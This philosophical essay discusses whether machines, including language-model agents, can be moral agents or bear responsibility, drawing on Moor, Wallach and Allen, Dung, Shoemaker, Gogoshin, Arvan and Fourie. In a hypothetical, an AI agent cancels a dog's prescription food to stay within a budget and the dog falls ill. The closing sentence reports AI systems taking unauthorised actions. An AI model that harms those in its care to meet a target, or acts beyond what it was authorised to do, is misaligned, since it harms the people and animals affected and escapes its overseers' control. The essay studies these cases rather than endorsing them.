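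Moral machines might also prevent people from misusing them. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt this because it is often unclear what counts as misuse. In their example, a woman who has been drinking tries to drive away from a violent partner, but her car detects the alcohol and won't start. The example can also support the case for moral machines, since this car only applies a simple rule. A car that could take the violence into account might let her leave, though it might also start for a drunk driver who lied about being in danger.

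Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, reply that there are strong reasons to keep developing artificial moral agents responsibly. Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, report that Formosa and Ryan agree that not every machine that could hurt someone needs moral reasoning, but think some do. A self-driving car, for instance, may have to brake in an emergency before any human could intervene. Formosa and Ryan mainly defend what the philosopher James Moor calls explicit ethical agents, which represent ethical principles and act on them.

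Sison and Redín answer that people still decide whether to put such cars on the road, so their use isn't inevitable. They point out that the existence of landmines doesn't oblige any government to lay them. The braking example is also weak because stopping quickly for a pedestrian requires only good sensors and brakes. The car would need moral judgement only if it had to choose between victims, or between a small risk to its passenger and a large one to somebody else.

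Language models, which companies now sell for general use, are a better example for Formosa and Ryan's argument. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins' advice to restrict where a machine operates worked for AlphaGo, but it is hard to apply to a model that users may ask about recipes, doses of medicine or plans for revenge. Its developers can't build a separate safeguard for every request, so they have some reason to train it to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

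Van Wynsberghe and Robbins call for a moratorium on selling robots that "claim" to have ethical reasoning skills, to protect the public while academics study the issues. A company could comply by selling the same robot without the claim.

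## Degrees and kinds of moral agency

In 2006 James Moor distinguished four kinds of ethical agent, with machines that merely have good or bad effects at one end and human beings at the other. Formosa and Ryan defend one of these kinds, the explicit ethical agent. On Moor's scheme, a machine can be an ethical agent in one sense and not in another. A cash machine doesn't reason about ethics, but its designers built it to hand over the right amount of money, which is an ethical consideration of a sort. The robots that van Wynsberghe and Robbins want to keep off the market do reason about ethics.

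### Moor's four kinds

Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, describes them like this:

- An ethical impact agent is one whose actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not. In Qatar, for example, robots that ride racing camels have reduced the need for enslaved boys to do it.
- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually to do with safety or security. An aircraft's warning system, which alerts the pilots when the ground is too close, is one.
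- An explicit ethical agent can pick out ethical information in a variety of situations and work out what to do, even when its principles conflict. Moor's examples come from fiction, such as Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before acting.
- A full ethical agent can make ethical judgements about a wide range of situations, and also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adults do.

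One agent can belong to several kinds, and the kinds it belongs to can change. Moor imagines a program with the millennium bug, which treats dates after 2000 as earlier than those in the late 1990s. The same program is an ethical impact agent until 2000 and an unethical one afterwards.

In 2007 Moor thought explicit ethical agents were still some way off. He proposed to test for them by asking a robot to justify its decisions. If its justifications in some area were as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers, that would be evidence that it was competent in that area. By this test, the best language models are probably explicit ethical agents in at least some areas. Moor added that competence doesn't settle whether a machine should decide. For example, a woman may reasonably want to choose her own dinner even if a robot would choose well.

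Moor says that explicit ethical agents act *from* ethics and not merely according to it. He doesn't think they need consciousness for this, just as a chess program doesn't need it to play chess. Véliz disagrees, and claims that explicit and full ethical agents are a single category, because nothing without sentience can identify ethical problems and respond adequately to them. Moor had already described a "bright line" argument of this type, which holds that only full ethical agents are ethical agents.

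Véliz's claim could mean two things. If responding adequately means making a sensible decision and explaining it, she is predicting what unfeeling machines will be unable to do, and language models are evidence against her unless they have feelings. If it means responding because one cares, nothing a machine does could refute her, but then she is rejecting Moor's definition rather than showing that nothing fits it. His definition is lenient, since an explicit ethical agent must have general principles "or at least act as if it had" them, and something that only acts as if it had principles hardly seems to act from ethics.

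### One scale or several

In *How ethical is your ethical robot*, the roboticist Winfield argues that the steps between Moor's four kinds of ethical agent are unequal. He sees a small step from impact agents to implicit ones, a much bigger step to explicit ones, and then a "huge gulf" before full ethical agents, which he thinks would almost certainly need something close to human intelligence.

The four kinds of agent depend on different properties rather than on degrees of a single one. An impact agent qualifies through its effects, an implicit agent through its design, an explicit agent through its reasoning, and a full agent partly through its consciousness and free will. A woman alone on a desert island is a full ethical agent even though nobody designed her to be safe and even if her actions affect no one. A mouse is presumably conscious but can't reason about ethics. Greater intelligence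 could therefore turn an implicit agent into an explicit one without bringing it closer to consciousness.

In *Moral Machines*, Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen plot machines on two dimensions, autonomy (in the engineer's sense) and sensitivity to moral considerations. Allen (2010), in *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, explains the regions of the plot. In operational morality, the designers foresee the situations a machine will meet and decide in advance what it should do. In functional morality, the machine has some capacity of its own to detect morally relevant features and choose accordingly. Full moral agency is what human beings have. Allen says that the distinctions between these categories aren't sharp.

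Wallach gives the example of a robot that takes medicine to an elderly patient who refuses it. The robot has operational morality if its designers have told it to try again in ten minutes and then ring a relative. A robot with functional morality might try to find out whether the patient is confused, feels sick or has decided to stop the treatment, and respond differently in each case. Allen thinks such sensitivity includes noticing people's emotions. If the robot's insistence makes the patient angry, it should reconsider, but it shouldn't do whatever would please the patient.

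An autopilot has a good deal of autonomy but hardly any moral sensitivity, while a program that advises doctors on ethical dilemmas may have the opposite combination, so neither is simply more advanced than the other. More autonomy isn't always progress, because a machine that acts alone without detecting the harm it causes is more dangerous than one that waits for instructions.

Wallach and Allen grade machines on two real abilities, but it is unclear whether enough of both would amount to full moral agency. Neither axis measures consciousness, and a Kantian would say that a machine could run for years without an operator and still never give itself a law. Allen leaves open how far machines could go. He is more interested in whether they can weigh the factors that matter in ethical decisions, a question he considers urgent whether or not the machines are conscious or free.

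### An autopilot, a software agent and a child

Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, uses five dimensions. They describe agency in general, not moral agency:

- Goal-directedness: at the lowest level, attributing goals to the system helps to predict it, as it does with bacteria and chess engines but not pocket calculators. At a higher level, the system works out where its possible actions would lead and how good each result would be.
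- Autonomy: the system can start acting without a prompt, and relies more on what it learns than on what its designers put in.
- Efficacy: it can change the world without people carrying out or supervising its actions.
- Planning: it has learned to do things now because they will be useful later.
- Intentionality: it acts for reasons. Dung holds that having beliefs, and being able to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or revise them, is enough for this.

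Suppose Mrs Hall flies to Spain for a week and leaves her dog at home. Leo, the ten-year-old next door, has agreed to feed and walk it. A language-model agent orders the dog's food and deals with the vet, but needs Mrs Hall's approval for every payment. The table shows rough scores from 0 to 3 for the autopilot on her plane, the agent and Leo.

| Dimension | Autopilot | Language-model agent | Leo |
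|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | 1: holds a course in changing winds | 2: compares ways to get the food delivered | 3: weighs what he wants against what will happen |
| Autonomy | 1: runs by itself once a pilot engages it, but doesn't learn | 1: works by itself once it has a task | 3: starts things unasked and develops new interests |
| Efficacy | 2: steers the plane while the pilots watch | 1: can't pay for anything without approval | 3: fills the bowl himself |
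| Planning | 0: follows a route that somebody entered | 3: schedules the whole week | 2: plans an afternoon |
| Intentionality | 0: can't consider reasons | 1: states and revises reasons, which may not be its own | 3: acts for reasons and can question them |

Leo scores higher than the autopilot on every dimension, so he has more agency than it does however much each dimension matters. The language-model agent is harder to place. It plans better than Leo but scores lower on everything else, and it beats the autopilot at planning but not at efficacy. To rank all three, we would have to give each dimension a weight and add up the results:

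S = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅,

where a₁ to a₅ are a system's scores and the weights w₁ to w₅ add up to 1.

| Weights | Autopilot | Language-model agent | Leo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 for each dimension | 0.8 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| 0.8 for planning, 0.05 for each of the others | 0.2 | 2.65 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 for efficacy, 0.05 for each of the others | 1.7 | 1.15 | 2.95 |

The agent ranks first, second or last depending on the weights, and the scores don't determine which weights to use. Dung accepts this and says it doesn't always make sense to ask which of two systems has more agency.

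Someone with a particular purpose can still have good reason to choose certain weights. An insurer worried about accidents should care a lot about efficacy, but efficacy seems to matter very little for blame. Dung says people with locked-in syndrome, who can communicate only with their eyes, have diminished agency because they lack efficacy. But if a woman with the syndrome spells out a cruel message to her sister, she is as much to blame for it as someone who types one.

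A weighted sum also lets a high score on one dimension make up for a zero on another, but responsibility requires some capacities whatever the total score. The autopilot wouldn't be a candidate for blame if it still couldn't consider reasons, however well it could plan.

### Blaming a ten-year-old

On Tuesday Leo goes to play football, although he knows that the dog hasn't eaten. Most people would blame him, but less than they would blame a man of thirty. Philosophers can explain this in different ways. Let c be how well an agent can recognise moral reasons and act on them, and let R be how responsible it is. On a threshold view, there is a level t such that

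R = 0 if c < t, and R = 1 if c ≥ t.

On a scalar view there is no such level, and R simply rises with c.

Milder blame for Leo is only weak evidence for the scalar view, because someone who believes in a threshold can explain it too. She can say that Leo has the general capacities of a responsible agent, but that turning down the game was harder for him than for an adult. We make similar allowances for an exhausted adult without concluding that he is only partly a moral agent. The fact that children mature gradually is better evidence for a scalar view. The law often sets a fixed age for responsibility because courts need a rule they can apply, so a legal age limit doesn't show that children's capacities change suddenly at that age.

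On a purely scalar view, any capacity at all brings some responsibility, so a toddler with a faint grasp of other people's pain would deserve faint resentment for biting someone. But the toddler seems to deserve none. The most plausible view combines degrees of responsibility with a somewhat blurred threshold, below which there is no responsibility and above which responsibility grows with capacity. On this view, a machine would have to pass the threshold to be responsible at all, and even then it might be much less responsible than an adult.

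The threshold may also vary with the subject. Leo understands hunger well enough to be blameworthy for not feeding the dog, but he might not understand what is wrong with reading Mrs Hall's letters. A machine's abilities may vary even more from one subject to another. Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, doubts that machines will have full moral competence, but allows that more limited systems may be feasible in restricted areas of public morality, where sensitivity matters less. Even if such a system made good decisions within its area, it would be blameworthy for a bad one only if it had the capacities of a responsible agent.

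### Animals that act for moral reasons

Rowlands (2012), in *¿Pueden los animales ser morales?*, calls an animal a moral subject if moral considerations motivate it at least some of the time. He thinks that emotions with moral content can motivate animals in this way. For example, a dog that leaves its food to sit beside someone who is crying may be acting for a moral reason if it does so because the person is upset, but nobody would blame the dog if it had kept eating. In *Animal Morality*, Rowlands recalls that medieval courts tried and executed animals, which he considers silly because animals aren't responsible for what they do.

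If Rowlands is right, the dog meets one part of the usual definition of a moral agent but not the other, since it can act for moral reasons but isn't responsible. Ring, in *The Moral Agency of Animals*, objects to both claims. She argues that Rowlands's moral subjects merely respond to moral reasons, because acting *for* a reason requires being able to keep track of it. She also thinks he confuses moral agency with moral autonomy, an ideal that only some human beings can aim at, and so excuses some animals too easily.

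Rowlands's animals are moral subjects but aren't responsible for what they do, because they lack the understanding that responsibility requires. Understanding is one of the conditions that language models come closest to meeting. A language model can discuss at length whether it ought to act on feelings, which a dog can't do, but it may lack the feelings that a dog has. Anyone who wants to excuse a model therefore needs a different reason, such as its lack of experience or the origin of its values.

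### Three types of responsibility

David Shoemaker thinks that our mixed reactions to some people have a similar explanation. We hesitate over whether to blame them because they can be responsible in one way and not in another. Shoemaker, in *Responsibility From the Margins*, distinguishes three types of responsibility:

| Type | What we assess | Typical responses |
|---|---|---|
| Attributability | The agent's character | Admiration or disdain |
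| Answerability | The agent's judgement about reasons | Pride or regret |
| Accountability | The agent's regard for others | Gratitude or anger |

*Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (Gogoshin, 2021) reports that Daniel Tigard has extended this account to machines. On his view, a machine with the features needed for one type of responsibility is responsible in that respect, even if it lacks those needed for other types.

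Suppose Mrs Hall tells the language-model agent to keep the week's spending under £40, and it cancels the dog's food for kidney disease. The dog falls ill. To decide whether the cancellation is attributable to the agent's character, researchers could give the agent many similar tasks. If it regularly put small savings before an animal's health, that tendency would be a trait of the agent, much like the ruthlessness that Altehenger and colleagues find in their taxi. If it did so only when the budget came at the start of the message, the behaviour would be a quirk.

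For answerability, the agent would have to govern its actions by its judgements about reasons. If it told Mrs Hall that it had been wrong to put the budget first, that would count towards answerability if the new judgement controlled its next order, but not if it cancelled the food again on Thursday. Accountability is the hardest type for a machine to achieve, particularly if regard for others involves sharing their feelings. So Mrs Hall might reasonably think badly of the agent and ask it to explain itself, without being right to feel angry with it.

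This result depends on the three types being separable. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, Smith (2012) defends a unified account of responsibility against Shoemaker's division. In *Judgmental Alternatives, Empathy, and Moral Responsibility*, Talbert (2018) argues that Shoemaker's case for requiring different capacities for each type is too weak to keep the types separate. If they are right, Tigard's machines can't become partly responsible by qualifying for only one type, but they could still have the capacities for a single, unified kind of responsibility to a low degree.

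### Robots in the moral community

Gogoshin defends a more generous proposal, on which a robot could be a responsible member of the moral community just by reliably following moral rules. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To be morally responsible is to be a fitting target of our practices of praising and blaming.
2. These practices reflect and shape how people behave, not their reasons for behaving that way.
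3. So an agent that can reliably behave as morality demands is responsible.
4. Some robots could do this.
5. So some robots could be responsible.

In Gogoshin's view, moral agency comes in degrees, with moral autonomy at the top, but responsibility requires only a modest amount. Requiring more, Gogoshin says, would exclude many people who already belong to the moral community. Meeting this modest requirement doesn't give robots the rights that people have because of their capacity to suffer.

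To support the second premise, Gogoshin describes a man who promises to help a friend move house but stays in a bar to watch the end of a match. His friend's resentment hurts him, which makes him less likely to do it again. But the hurt isn't what made breaking the promise wrong, so the resentment has trained his behaviour without directly improving his grasp of moral reasons.

That may be a fair account of what resentment does, but it doesn't show that resentment is only about behaviour. If the friend learned that the man had missed the move because he was taking a stranger to hospital, the resentment would normally disappear, even though the man still hadn't turned up. We have to infer people's motives from what they do and say, but we still care about the motives. Blaming a rule-following robot also seems pointless if blame doesn't hurt it. Gogoshin replies that humans need this sensitivity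 to comply with morality. But if robots can comply without it, it is less clear why blaming them would be fitting.

### Varieties that aren't degrees

*Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem* (Arvan, 2022) sorts possible machines by how they would understand morality. "Inhuman" agents would learn or carry out moral rules without understanding them as we do. "Better-Human" agents would understand them somewhat as we do but without some of our errors, and "Human-Like" agents would have a moral psychology like ours. Arvan uses "artificial moral agent" as a technical term and leaves open which of these machines would really be moral agents.

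Each variety has its own dangers. An Inhuman agent might be told to ignore any preference for making others suffer, with "suffering" defined as visible distress. Arvan points out that it would then try to free prisoners and stop parents from sending a naughty child to his room. Correcting some human errors in a Better-Human agent could magnify others. A Human-Like agent would probably share our failings, and might also be conscious and have a claim to freedom, so people would have to decide how much control they could rightly have over it.

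These varieties don't form a scale of responsibility. A Better-Human agent might reach better verdicts than a Human-Like one and still be less like the beings we normally blame. Arvan cites evidence that ordinary people also separate wrongness from blame. They will call an unsophisticated AI's action wrongful, but they tend to blame only systems that can understand what others are thinking.

More recently, *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight types. Fourie considers three of them conventional, such as the legal agency of a company, and three contested, such as the moral agency of a company. The two controversial types are the moral and legal agency of individual non-humans. Fourie thinks it unlikely that any AI system is an individual moral agent,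 but argues that lawmakers could consider legal agency for AI without settling the moral question.

Children show why the distinction is useful. Leo, a child, has legal rights, but he generally can't make contracts and isn't legally accountable in the way an adult would be. He may still be to blame for neglecting the dog. But calling a machine a legal agent wouldn't show that it was partly a moral one, just as registering a company doesn't give it a conscience. Fourie's scheme can be used to classify types of agent, but other arguments are needed to establish whether something is an agent of a given type.

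### Is responsibility a fixed sum?

If the language-model agent is even slightly responsible for the dog's illness, the company that made it may want to argue that it deserves less of the blame. Allen takes seriously the worry that talk of machine agents helps people abdicate responsibility, though he suggests that the phrase "artificial moral agent" may sound odd enough to put users on their guard. That seems optimistic now that companies routinely sell products they call "agents".

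The company's claim assumes that there is a fixed amount of responsibility to go round. If r₁ to rₙ are the shares of everyone involved, they would have to satisfy

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ = 1,

so that any share for the machine would come out of somebody else's. This can't be right about blame. If it were, a murderer could cut his own blame to a tenth by recruiting nine equally willing accomplices. Each of them can be fully to blame, because each person's blame depends on what he did, what he knew and what he could have done instead.

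Compensation does work like a fixed sum. If the vet charges £300, Mrs Hall can recover £300 in total, so whatever the company pays reduces what others have to pay. People may confuse the two because courts often deal with both at once.

Another agent's choice can reduce our blame, but for a different reason. If a man lends a neighbour a kitchen knife and the neighbour stabs someone, the man isn't to blame if he had no reason to expect it. He would be to blame if the neighbour had told him what the knife was for, even though the neighbour chose just as freely. Likewise, the company's blame for the dog's illness depends on whether it knew, or should have found out, that its agent would put a budget before an animal's health, whatever the agent's moral status.

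Véliz's fear that makers will escape blame could still come true if people treat blame as a fixed sum. But refusing to call machines moral agents doesn't guarantee that anyone else will take responsibility. Fourie notes that after OpenAI and Anthropic reported unauthorised actions by their systems, nobody attributed those actions to any particular agent, whether the companies or the individual developers who had set up the tests.
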